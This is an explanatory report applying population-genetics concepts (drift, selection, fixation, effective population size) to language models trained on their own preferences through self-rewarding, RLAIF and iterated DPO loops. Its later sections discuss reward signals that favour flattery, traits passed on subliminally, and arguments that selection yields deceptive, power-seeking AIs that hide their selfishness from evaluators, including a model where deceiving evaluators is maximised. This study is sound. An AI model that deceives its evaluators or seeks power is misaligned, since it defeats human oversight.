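# Drift and selection in language models trained on their own preferences

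## Self-preference training, drift, selection and fixation

Self-preference training is any repeated training procedure in which a language model, or a close relative of it, judges the answers used to train the next version, or in which the model's own answers automatically count as better. Developers use such procedures in post-training, which shapes how a model answers people after it has learned to predict text from a large corpus. For instance, Anthropic writes in its introduction to a new constitution for its model Claude that Claude ranks possible responses, and that these rankings can be used to train future Claude models. Population genetics, the study of how inherited variants become common or rare, provides tools for analyzing how self-preference training affects a model's habits.

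Suppose a model opens one answer in twenty with a compliment on the question. A developer gives it a thousand prompts, and it writes two answers to each. A second model picks one answer from each pair. The developer trains the first model on the thousand chosen answers, then repeats the process with the new version. Nobody asks for compliments to be added or removed. After ten rounds, compliments may have become rare, fluctuated around their starting frequency, or spread to nearly every answer.

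The outcome depends mostly on whether compliments affect which answer the second model keeps and, if they don't, on how many answers go into training each time. From here on, a trait is a measurable behavioural tendency, such as giving compliments. The loop is the whole procedure, and a round is one pass through it (generate answers, choose among them, train, measure). The pool is the set of candidate answers in a round, and the judge is whatever ranks or scores them.

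### How a choice changes the model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to train on chosen answers. The data are prompts with one answer each, and training adjusts the model's weights (its numerical parameters) to make each answer more probable. People often write the answers, but an earlier model can also generate them. SFT has no way to mark an answer as bad, so it makes everything in the data more probable, including any compliments.

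A preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, supplies that notion. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In their example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, a user asks who the South African president is. The rejected answer is "Jacob Zuma". The chosen answer names Cyril Ramaphosa, then adds that political positions can change and that the user should check the latest sources. The label does not record whether the rater liked the name, the extra length or the caution, so a model that trains on many such pairs may pick up all of them.

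To build a reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that gives a single number, and fit it to preference labels so that chosen answers score above rejected ones. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which one answer's chance of beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. For example, an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of winning. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model as it was after SFT.

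Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same penalised objective, worked out what the best possible model under it would look like, and used the result to write a loss directly in terms of the language model's own probabilities:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\bigr)\bigr], \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\log\bigl(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr)
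$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ the average over the set of pairs $\mathcal{D}$. The model in training gives an answer the probability $\pi_\theta$, and the reference model gives it $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. $s(y)$ is positive if the answer has become more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if it has become less likely. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. Pairs that the model orders wrongly by this measure contribute much more to the update than pairs it already orders correctly.

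The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference model. At the optimum, a one-point lead in score multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the chosen answer rather than the rejected one by about 2.7 if $\beta$ is 1, and by about 22,000 if $\beta$ is 0.1. Training on limited data for a limited time may not get near that optimum, but a small $\beta$ still allows a fairly mild preference to move a model far from the reference.

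Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human rater with a model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), an off-the-shelf language model reads a text with two candidate answers and assigns each a probability of being the better one. The researchers show it each pair in both orders and average the results, because such models tend to favour an answer for its position. They then train a reward model on these labels and use it for reinforcement learning, as with human labels. A shorter variant omits the reward model, and the labelling model scores each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The labeller can be much larger than the model being trained, the same size, or the same checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) from which training starts.

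### Four kinds of loop

Any of these methods becomes a loop once the newly trained model supplies data for the next round. These loops differ mainly in who or what judges the answers.

In the simplest case, nothing selects among the model's answers. The model answers a set of prompts, and its successor is trained by SFT on the unfiltered answers. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) built loops of this kind in which every round started from the original model's weights, so each version passed only its generated text to the next. Copying without a judge is the natural baseline because any trait that spreads this way does so without a preference for it.

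A fixed AI judge adds selection to training, with the same judge choosing between answers in every round, as when a developer repeats RLAIF with the same labeller. The judge's weights stay the same, but its behaviour may change because the answers it judges have changed. Lee and colleagues describe a version of this problem in which the reward model goes "stale" because it learned from the first model's answers and later has to score answers increasingly unlike them.

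Some developers train the judge along with the model. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a single model write the answers and score them, so each round of training changed both how it wrote and how it judged. They wanted to remove the limit set by a frozen judge, which cannot improve. *J-Zero* (2026) has the same aim but uses a separate judge, trained on preference pairs built inside the loop. With either method, the standard for judging a trait such as the compliment can change while the trait itself is changing.

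Iterated DPO can be run without anyone comparing the two answers in a pair. Roe and colleagues simulated users who consistently prefer the newest model by taking the chosen answer in each pair from the latest version and the rejected one from the original model. In the main version of the experiment, each round continued from the previous round's weights (continual training). In another version, each round restarted from the original weights (reinitialised training).

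In this report, "iterated DPO" refers to a type of loop that repeats DPO with the model's own recent answers as the chosen ones by construction. Yuan and colleagues also train with DPO and call their framework "iterative DPO", a name they took from earlier work in which the judge was a fixed external reward model. DPO trains on pairs of answers but does not specify where the pairs come from. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training signals, lists people, reusable judges and self-generated comparisons as possible sources.

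### The terms from population genetics

An allele is one variant of a gene, and its frequency is its share of all copies of that gene in a population. The shells of the land snail *Cepaea nemoralis* are mostly pink in some populations and mostly yellow in others, and biologists have argued since the 1950s about whether local conditions favour one colour or the colours shifted by chance. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, applies these terms to models, treating a fact, a capability or a mode of behaviour as the allele and the probability that the model produces it as the frequency. The compliment in the opening example has a frequency of 5%.

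Drift is change through accidents of sampling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates it with an urn containing five red balls and five blue ones. A blindfolded person draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back, ten times over, then fills a second urn with ten balls of the noted colours. The second urn will have exactly five red balls only about a quarter of the time. If it has seven, each draw in the next round has a 70% chance of being red, and nothing pulls the mixture back toward half. As the process repeats, an urn eventually comes out all one colour and every later urn is the same, which geneticists call fixation.

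Selection happens when the choice depends on what was drawn. Suppose the person now draws two balls for each note, putting each one back before drawing the next, and notes red if either is red. If half the balls in the urn are red, they will note red three times in four on average. A judge that always prefers compliments chooses between two answers in the same way. In the opening example, 5% of answers contain a compliment, so about 10% of pairs contain at least one, and about 10% of the training data will too. If the model copies its data exactly, the share rises to about 19% and then 34% in the next two rounds, and passes 99% in the seventh. A judge that always avoids compliments would keep one only when both answers had one, which would cut the share to one answer in 400 after a single round. Real judges are rarely so consistent, and a weaker preference takes longer to change the share.

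Mutation is the appearance of variants that the parents lacked. A model that samples its words with some randomness can produce a phrase absent from its training data, and training itself copies inexactly. Some networks assign probability to things they have never seen, and Gilestro represents this tendency as a mutation rate. Learner bias is inexact copying that leans consistently one way because the model learns some patterns more readily than others. It can shift a trait even in a loop that has no judge, which makes it easy to confuse with selection.

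Migration brings in variants from another population. Gilestro's counterpart to migration is verified real data that a developer adds to each generation's training set, and answers from an unrelated model would do the same. Migration matters most near fixation. An urn with only blue balls stays blue under any rule for drawing balls, but after one red ball is added from outside, chance or preference can change the mix of colors again.

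Fixation has to be defined slightly more loosely for language models than for balls, because a model gives some small probability to almost any string of words. A trait is fixed in a model when practically every relevant answer shows it. For example, a habit of complimenting questions can reach fixation only among answers to questions. Drift and selection can both lead to fixation, so fixation alone doesn't show which of them caused it.

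### Why the cause matters

Drift has no preferred direction. Over many repetitions of the blindfolded experiment, some sequences of urns turn red and others blue, but the average share of red stays at half. Drift also weakens as samples grow. With ten draws from the half-and-half urn, the share of red in the next urn has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, and with a thousand draws about 1.6. The two-ball rule, by contrast, gives 75% red on average for an urn of any size, and the results vary less around that average as the sample grows.

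A developer can reduce drift in a trait by training on more answers per round. If the trait is spreading because the judge favors it, training on more answers only makes the spread more regular, so the developer has to change the judge or the pool of answers instead. Drift may move the next model in the opposite direction, while an unchanged judge choosing among similar answers will probably push it in the same direction again.

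Directionless change can still do damage, particularly to rare behaviour. Gilestro compares it to the way rare surnames disappear from small villages even though nobody is trying to get rid of them. If the model that gives a compliment in one of every twenty answers trained on only twenty of its own answers, chosen at random, there would be a 36% chance that none of them contained a compliment. A rare but useful habit, such as admitting a mistake, could be lost in the same way, which would be more harmful.

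Selection does not imply improvement, because a filter can select for flattery as well as for correct proofs. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) separates the two forces in the public text that models learn from. Reuse without a filter produces drift, while publication, ranking and verification produce selection. In Riis's analysis, the effect of selection on the text depends on what the filter rewards.

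A recent case at OpenAI looks much more like selection than chance. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality option. Staff compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words, and in 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the signal tended to score answers with those words higher. This preference was consistent but unintended. OpenAI also found many creature words in the SFT data for the later GPT-5.5, and describes a cycle in which reward makes the habit more common and training on the resulting answers reinforces it. Selection and copying probably both contributed, but OpenAI does not estimate how much each did.

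Philosophers disagree about whether drift and selection are separate processes. Jeler's *Two kinds of drift?* describes one camp that treats drift as indiscriminate sampling and selection as discriminate sampling, and another that treats them as two aspects of a single process. One difficulty is that fitter organisms sometimes reproduce less because of bad luck, and it is unclear whether such an outcome counts as drift or selection. One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Millstein, is to classify processes by their causes rather than their outcomes. On this view, a process is selection if heritable differences between individuals causally affect which of them reproduce, even when the result is improbable.

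This reply suits training loops well because a developer can test the causal question by giving the judge the same answer with and without the compliment and checking whether the verdict changes. A single rising curve is much weaker evidence of selection, since drift can also produce one. In most loops with a judge, selection and drift both act in the same round. The judge's preference sets the average movement, and the finite number of answers scatters the results around it.

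### The word "drift"

Much writing on AI uses "drift" for change of any kind. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) it means a model's progressive divergence from an assigned role, which can happen within one conversation and without any training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses it for a shift away from the model's usual assistant character that topics such as therapy and philosophy consistently cause. *Value Drifts* (2025) uses it for changes in a model's values during post-training, including changes that researchers deliberately produce with strongly slanted preference data. Liu and colleagues warn that a model may "drift" from its reference model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model, which a geneticist would call selection, based on a flawed measure of reward. Roe and colleagues write of "directional drift", which is nearly a contradiction in genetics, where drift is random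 in direction.

Geneticists have also used "drift" in more than one sense. Sewall Wright, one of the founders of the theory, later extended the term to fluctuations in mutation, migration and selection, and critics urged the term "sampling drift" for the original idea. From here on, this report uses the narrow sense, close to that in the Encyclopedia of Biodiversity (2001), which defines genetic drift as evolutionary change caused by random sampling in a finite population. In a training loop, drift is a change in a trait's frequency caused by chance alone. If the cause hasn't been established, the right word is "change".

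## Deciding what counts as the population, the trait and a generation

A frequency is a share of some population, and a training loop contains several possible populations. "Compliments have reached 60%" could mean that one model opens 60% of its answers with a compliment, that six out of ten repetitions of the same training produced a model that always does so, or that six of the ten most popular chatbots always do. A judge that scores compliments higher acts directly only on the first of these shares. Researchers therefore have to choose the population before they ask whether drift or selection is at work. That choice also determines what counts as a generation and a parent.

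### Lewontin's three conditions

Biologists have a standard checklist for deciding whether selection can act on a population. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ in their features (variation), different features lead to different rates of survival and reproduction (differential fitness), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

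None of the three mentions genes. Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that Darwin already applied natural selection to languages. In Lewontin's 1985 restatement of the list, quoted in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, heredity means simply that offspring resemble their parents in their traits. The later wording suits training loops better because a developer can measure whether a new model's answers resemble the ones it trained on, whereas an answer's lifetime reproductive success is hard even to define.

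If variation and heredity hold but differential fitness doesn't, a trait can still change through drift or learner bias, but not through selection.

### Three candidate populations

| Population | What reproduces | What offspring inherit | What varies | One generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from one model | Answers that enter the training data | Wording and habits, as far as the next model copies them | Answers to the same prompt | One round |
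| Replicate runs of one loop | Each run's current model | Weights, text or both | The trait's frequency from run to run | One round in every run |
| Successive or competing models | Models that developers build on or imitate | Weights, data and design ideas | Whatever developers change, plus chance | One release |

Answers are the natural population for most questions about self-preference training. They vary even for a single prompt, and they differ in fitness if the judge keeps some kinds more often than others. Heredity is less obvious because no single answer has offspring. Training uses all the chosen answers to update one set of weights, so every new answer descends from all of them. A developer can still check whether a training set with more compliments produces a model that gives more compliments. If it does, the trait is heritable enough to calculate how its frequency changes between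 generations.

Replicate runs repeat the same loop with different random seeds, which fix the order of the data and the sampling of answers. Trait frequencies vary between runs, and each model resembles its predecessor. But every model has exactly one successor regardless of its traits, so the runs don't differ in fitness and there is no selection among them. This makes replicates a good control for separating chance, which scatters the runs, from systematic effects, which move them in the same direction.

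Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, provide an unusually clear case of selection. They fine-tuned a small model to answer as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. The questions differed only in their labels. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to A-labelled questions. Alice took over in all five runs, and accuracy on B-labelled questions fell from 40% to zero. When they rewarded correct answers to B-labelled questions instead, Bob took over. Drift from an even start would have sent some runs each way regardless of the reward.

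If a developer runs ten replicates and continues only from the best-scoring one, the runs differ in whether they leave a successor, so selection acts on runs too.

Most writing about "AI evolution" treats whole models as the population. A single line of versions, each replacing the last, has heredity but no rivals within a generation, so there is no selection. Competing models do meet all three conditions. Boudry (2025) accepts this much in *The Selfish Machine*: GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini supply the variation, the line from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 shows descent, and the market eliminates the failures. Selection at this level can oppose selection inside a training loop. For example, an AI judge might favour compliments in every round while customers leave for a chatbot that gives fewer.

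### The replicator equation

For a population of answers, the simplest model of selection sorts all possible answers into a fixed number of types and ignores chance. The model in training gives type $i$ with probability $p_i$, and answers of that type earn an average reward $r_i$, so the mean reward is $\bar r = \sum_j p_j r_j$. The probabilities come from adjustable numbers called logits, through the softmax function:

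$$
p_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}, \qquad \dot p_i = p_i\Bigl(\dot\eta_i - \sum_j p_j\,\dot\eta_j\Bigr)
$$

A dot means a rate of change. Differentiating the first formula gives the second, and all that remains is to find how fast training moves each logit.

Ordinary gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to the slope of the mean reward, which works out as $p_i(r_i - \bar r)$. Natural-gradient ascent corrects the slopes for how much a change in the logits really changes the probabilities. It does so by undoing multiplication by the Fisher information matrix, $F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$. The vector of slopes happens to equal $Fr$, so the correction leaves $\dot\eta_i = r_i$, up to a constant common to all the logits that has no effect on the probabilities. Substituting this into the second formula gives the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory:

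$$
\dot p_i = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)
$$

A type's share of the answers grows when its reward is above the mean and shrinks when its reward is below it. With only two types, the equation becomes $\dot p = p(1-p)(r_1 - r_0)$, so a favoured habit spreads slowly while it is rare, fastest when half the answers show it, and slowly again near fixation. The mean reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of reward across the types. The Price equation extends this analysis to any measurable trait of an answer, such as its length.

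The equation also implies that the ratio between two equally rewarded types stays constant, since $\log(p_i/p_j)$ changes at the rate $r_i - r_j$. Barzdukas and colleagues note that this is not true of ordinary softmax gradient training, where the log ratio of two types that both earn $r$ changes at the rate $(p_i - p_j)(r - \bar r)$. As long as both earn more than the average, the more common type grows relative to the other.

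The natural gradient and the ordinary gradient can produce very different results. Suppose 6% of answers are correct and contain a compliment, 3% are correct without one, and 91% are wrong. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. When training has raised the share of correct answers to 90%, the natural gradient yields 60% correct with a compliment and 30% correct without one, while the ordinary gradient yields about 81% and 9%.

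Barzdukas and colleagues leave open how the equally good types end up. In this example, the more common one takes over completely. Their proof shows that the values of $e^{-\eta}$ for the two correct types differ by a constant, which caps the logit of the rarer type. The logits' rates of change under the ordinary gradient also sum to zero, so as the logit for wrong answers falls without limit, the logit of the more common type must rise without limit, because the rarer type's cannot.

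Compliments would thus go to fixation among correct answers because the training rule favours whatever is already common, which is a form of learner bias. The reward does not depend on compliments, and the model has no element of chance. Someone who saw only the rising curve would probably attribute it to the judge.

Real training differs from both versions. Developers take finite steps on finite samples, which reintroduces drift, and answer types share the model's weights instead of each having its own logit. The replicator equation is best used as a baseline for what reward alone would do.

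### Selection on what produces the answers

Training changes a model's answers by changing the computations that produce them. The behavioral selection model, a 2025 framework for predicting AI motivations, treats those computations as what spreads. It defines a cognitive pattern as a computation inside a model that affects the model's actions, perhaps only in certain contexts. A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to those actions, which one could in principle measure by removing the pattern and seeing how the probabilities of those actions change. A pattern gains influence when training reinforces the behaviour it causes.

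To predict whether a pattern will spread, one traces what behaviour it leads to and whether training reinforces that behaviour, regardless of what the developer intended. If a judge scores flattering answers higher, patterns that produce flattery gain influence, and patterns that produce only frank answers lose some.

Barzdukas and colleagues describe their mechanism as a clean special case of this framework, and one of their experiments shows how much an unrewarded trait can spread along with a rewarded behaviour. They trained a model to answer B-labelled questions correctly when it reasoned in Chinese and A-labelled ones correctly when it reasoned in English, and to refuse otherwise. They then rewarded correct answers to B-labelled questions, but never rewarded the choice of language itself. Chinese reasoning rose from 42% to 97% on B-labelled questions. It also rose from 40% to 95% on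 A-labelled questions, where the share of correct answers fell from 55% to 11%. Because this training did not include A-labelled questions, counting correct answers during it would have shown only an improvement.

The framework is better at ruling out patterns that score badly than at predicting which high-scoring pattern will gain the most influence, because several patterns can cause the same behaviour in training. A model might give accurate answers because it has a general tendency toward accuracy, because it predicts what the judge will approve, or because it has many narrow habits that happen to cover the training prompts. The judge receives the same answers in each case, so it cannot favour one pattern over another, yet the three could lead to very different behaviour on new prompts. Which pattern gains the most influence depends on other factors, such as how common each was after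 pretraining, how simple each is, and the order in which training happened to reinforce them. A pattern that never affects behaviour in training is not reinforced, however well it would have scored. Developers also test models before release, which adds another stage of selection with its own criteria.

### Inheritance through unrelated data

Counting compliments in the training data assumes that a trait reaches the next model through answers that display it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found a case where it doesn't, which they called subliminal learning. In the set-up described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a teacher model instructed to be obsessed with cats continues sequences of numbers. The sequences contain no references to cats, but a student model trained on them sometimes picks up the obsession. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the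 GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Cloud and colleagues observed the effect only when teacher and student shared a base model. A simple argument suggests why. Suppose the teacher is the student's starting model plus a small change in the weights. That change slightly alters the teacher's output on every kind of text, so a student that learns to match the output, even on numbers, tends to move its weights partly in the direction of the same change. A student with unrelated weights has no such tendency when trained on the same numbers.

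Self-preference loops nearly always meet this condition, since every version descends from one original model, even when each round restarts from the original weights. Filtering out every answer that contains a compliment would stop the visible inheritance, but some tendency to compliment might still be passed on, possibly along with other traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that traits transfer in clusters, with similar traits rising together early in training and separating later.

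How much this matters in practice is uncertain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. If that is right, the effect is less of a concern in loops that train all the weights.

### Objections to treating training as selection

Lewontin's conditions don't require discrete units. Boudry and Friederich, for example, list empires among the marginal cases of natural selection, because they grow at different rates without clearly defined births. This helps with language models, where nobody can identify a copy of a cognitive pattern as a geneticist can identify a copy of an allele. A network's weights are continuous numbers that change together, and it is unclear where one pattern stops and the next begins. That is a reason to doubt confident claims about what is spreading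 inside a model, but a much weaker objection to claims about how often a trait appears in its answers, which are easy to count.

One update also changes many behaviours at once, so no trait evolves by itself. Breeders have the same problem when they select for one feature and get others along with it. Measuring several traits together solves part of the problem, but it would not have predicted the spread of Chinese reasoning to A-labelled questions, because answers to those questions earned no reward. A developer has to measure how far a change generalises beyond the training prompts.

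Developers design models as well as select among them. They write new data, replace the judge and change the architecture. A model of selection can handle these changes within a training loop, because the rules stay fixed between interventions and data from outside counts as migration. Between major releases, developers may change so much by design that selection explains little of the difference. The broader dispute about AI evolution is mostly about this point.

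### Breeding and running wild

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that AI systems in a competitive economy will meet Lewontin's conditions. He concluded that because natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, it will tend to produce selfish and power-seeking AIs.

Boudry and Friederich accept that Lewontin's conditions hold but deny that Hendrycks's conclusion follows. Their main example is the dog. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, so they meet the conditions, yet breeders have made most of them meek. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction and what they select for. In their view, Hendrycks starts from a minimal definition of natural selection, which covers breeding, but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild.

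Hendrycks answers that competition will push companies and governments to adopt whichever agents are most effective, and that those will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. Boudry replies that customers also select, and that aviation became much safer under fierce competition. Another objection is that a capable AI could work out the selection criteria and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI might do this, but say the argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be dangerous if they copied themselves and competed without human control.

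In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make much the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. Boudry disagreed with them about how close ecosystem scenarios are and called their assessment overstated. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they appealed to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not justify delay when the possible harm is irreversible.

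Boudry and Friederich seem right that Lewontin's conditions alone are not enough to predict which traits will win. But their reassurance applies only partly to self-preference training. The developer still decides which model to release, so this is breeding, but the developer has left the choice between individual answers to a model, perhaps one whose preferences nobody has examined. OpenAI's models came to mention goblins even though humans controlled their reproduction and no one wanted goblins. Darwin called this unconscious selection, a category between deliberate breeding and natural selection.

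### Models that design their successors

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, takes on the case where the models do the designing. Each possible program sits on an endlessly branching tree. Program $m$ proposes program $n$ as its successor with probability $Q_{nm}$, and people give the descendants of $m$ an amount of computing power $f_m$, which is its fitness. If $y_m(t)$ is the quantity of program $m$ in generation $t$, then

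$$
y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm}\, f_m\, y_m(t)
$$

In this model, each step can be a complete redesign and no program ever recurs, whereas biological mutations are small and later ones can undo them. The equation tracks proportions without sampling error, so the model includes selection and directed variation but no drift.

Fitness need not rise in this model, because a program might propose a worse successor, which proposes a worse one still. The lineage exponent determines long-run success. It is the average factor by which a program's descendants multiply per generation over the long run. For example, suppose one program has fitness 2 and all its descendants have fitness 1, while another has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 1.5. The second program's line is larger from the third generation on.

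Harris then adds a condition he calls η-locking, under which every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a copy of itself that only makes further copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's mean fitness converges to the highest value that any line of descent can reach or approach. The copies preserve what earlier programs achieved, even if a redesign turns out badly.

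Harris's result on deception uses the same condition. If fitness is the sum of a contribution from real capability and one from deceiving the evaluators, and descendants inherit the two independently, evolution drives both to their maximum. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment, which would remove the pressure to deceive people, though programs could still exploit flaws in the tests.

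Harris makes strong assumptions, leaving out communication between AIs, the merging of separate designs, and any adjustment of a program's design strategy to the rest of the population. The assumption that capability and deception are independent also matters a great deal, because a trade-off between them could put the joint maximum out of reach. Still, the argument about deception requires only that the evaluator's verdict depend on something besides real quality. Replacing the human evaluator with an AI judge that has its own biases would not remove that problem.

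## Working out what copying does when no judge chooses

Harris's equation includes selection but not chance. Detecting selection requires a baseline in which answers are copied at random, with none favoured. If a trait spreads much faster than it would under random copying, or spreads in every repetition, something other than chance is probably the cause. The standard model of random copying is named after Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher, who developed it around 1930.

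### The Wright–Fisher model

Suppose a share $p$ of a model's answers show a trait. The model writes $N$ answers independently, its successor trains on all of them, and the successor then shows the trait in exactly the share it saw. The number of training answers with the trait follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $N$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. If $p'$ is the new share, then

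$$
\mathbb{E}[p' \mid p] = p, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(p' \mid p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}
$$

The scatter is widest when half the answers show the trait, and it disappears when none or all of them do. As with the urns, every run eventually reaches one of those two states and stays there.

The probability of fixation follows directly. Since the average share over many runs stays at $p$, a fraction $p$ of them must end at 1. A compliment that starts in 5% of answers has a 5% chance of taking over by drift alone. (Selection changes this probability, sometimes by a lot.)

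For large $N$, the mean number of rounds until fixation or loss is approximately

$$
\bar t(p) = -2N\,\bigl[\,p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)\,\bigr]
$$

With 100 answers per round, a trait that starts at 50% takes about 139 rounds on average to either disappear or spread to every answer. For a trait that starts at 5%, the average is only about 40 rounds, but it is about 32 in the runs that lose the trait and about 195 in the one in twenty where the trait spreads to every answer.

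Most self-preference experiments last three to five rounds. Yuan and colleagues used 3,964 preference pairs in the first DPO round of their self-rewarding model. If the chosen answers were independent draws and half of them had some trait, drift would change the trait's share by a standard deviation of only about 0.8 percentage points per round, or about 1.8 points over five rounds. The mean time to fixation or loss would be about 5,500 rounds. Lowering that mean to five rounds would require using only about four pairs per round. Sampling drift alone therefore cannot fix a common trait in a typical loop, though it can remove a very rare one.

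### Effective population size

Real loops don't match the model's assumptions exactly, but many of the details don't matter. Blythe (2011), in *Neutral Evolution*, reviews random copying as a null model for changes in human language. He finds that models with several speakers, different kinds of memory or speakers of different ages often lead to the same equation for drift, with only the unit of time changed. In all of these models, every stored example is equally likely to be copied.

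This makes it possible to describe a complicated loop by a single number. The effective population size, $N_e$, is the size of the ideal random-sampling population that would show as much chance variation as the loop does:

$$
N_e = \frac{p(1-p)}{\mathrm{Var}(p' \mid p)}
$$

$N_e$ can be far smaller than the number of training answers, partly because answers to the same prompt resemble each other. If each round uses $m$ new prompts with $k$ answers each, and the trait has a correlation of $\rho$ between answers to the same prompt, then $N_e = mk/(1+(k-1)\rho)$. For example, a thousand answers to 50 prompts, with a correlation of 0.5, count as about 95 independent answers. With a correlation of 1, they count as 50, and writing more answers per prompt doesn't increase $N_e$.

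When every round reuses the same prompts, the choice of prompts adds no new random variation. But a set that happens to elicit compliments will do so in every round and every replicate, and the effect is easy to mistake for a systematic force.

Training also adds random variation. Two runs on identical data can produce different trait frequencies because their random seeds order the examples differently. Adding answers does not necessarily reduce this variation. If its standard deviation is five percentage points when half the answers show the trait, the 3,964 answers in the earlier example have an effective population size of only about 98.

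Even so, drift would need about 135 rounds on average to fix or eliminate the trait. But after five rounds, the trait's share would already vary across replicates with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. A climb from 50% to 65% in one run could therefore well be luck, even though it would look like a trend. When the effective population is small, drift can plausibly explain a rising curve many rounds before it can explain fixation.

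### Drift in a text corpus

Riis proves that the Wright–Fisher model exactly describes word frequencies in a simple loop where a model's output goes back into its corpus. The text comes from an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the $n-1$ words before it by counting what followed them in the corpus. If $n$ is 1, the model uses only how common each word is. Each round replaces a fraction $\alpha$ of the corpus with $M$ newly sampled words. A word with share $\mu$ keeps that share on average, with variance $\alpha^2\mu(1-\mu)/M$. Replacing the whole corpus gives the Wright–Fisher model with $N = M$. Replacing a quarter gives an effective population size of $16M$, so keeping old data greatly slows drift.

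The chance that a batch lacks the word is $(1-\mu)^M$. Under full replacement the loss is permanent, because this model assigns zero probability to any word absent from its training data.

Riis also ran the loop with $n = 3$ on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin. After twelve rounds of full replacement, 47% of Doyle's vocabulary survived, 45% of Austen's and 41% of Darwin's, but only 16% to 22% of their three-word sequences did. When each round replaced only a quarter of the corpus, at least 82% of each author's vocabulary remained. When a model loses a two-word context, it has to predict from one word instead. Many other phrases share that word, so the prose becomes more generic. Drift removes errors just as readily. When Riis added misspellings to Austen's text, the loop eliminated many of them along with rare correct words.

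A second theorem covers agents that look several words ahead before they publish. If they publish whatever they generate (descriptive publication), the corpus settles into a "shallow" state, in which longer stretches of text have no structure beyond what the n-gram model already produces. Longer-range structure survives under normative publication, where a rule rewards some quality that the n-gram model cannot produce by itself.

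Riis illustrates the difference with a five-word vocabulary. He measures the gap between the corpus and the n-gram model's own output by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. Over 40 rounds, the gap fell almost to zero under descriptive publication but settled at 2.57 bits under normative publication, out of a theoretical maximum of 4.64. The theorem covers "soft" rules that give near misses some chance of publication, whereas a strict cut-off can behave erratically.

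Because every probability in an n-gram model can be read directly, Riis can prove that rare forms disappear even when nothing selects against them. The survival rates for Doyle and Austen are a poor guide to transformers, the networks behind current language models, because a transformer gives unseen phrases some probability, applies what it learns in one context to others and, in post-training, starts from weights already shaped by pretraining. A phrase that vanishes from one training set can therefore reappear in a later one.

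Riis links n-gram dynamics to transformers with a third theorem, but does not claim that transformers follow those dynamics. The theorem shows that a model trained to predict the next word of a corpus moves as close to that corpus's word probabilities as its architecture allows. If drift has removed something from the corpus, later models are less likely to learn it.

### Collapse among equally good answers

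Chance can also decide between answers that a judge scores equally. In the earlier example of ordinary gradient training, the more common of two correct types took over even without chance. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version with random sampling. The model in this analysis can give any of $K$ good answers, each with a reward of 1, or one bad answer with a reward of 0, and each answer has its own logit.

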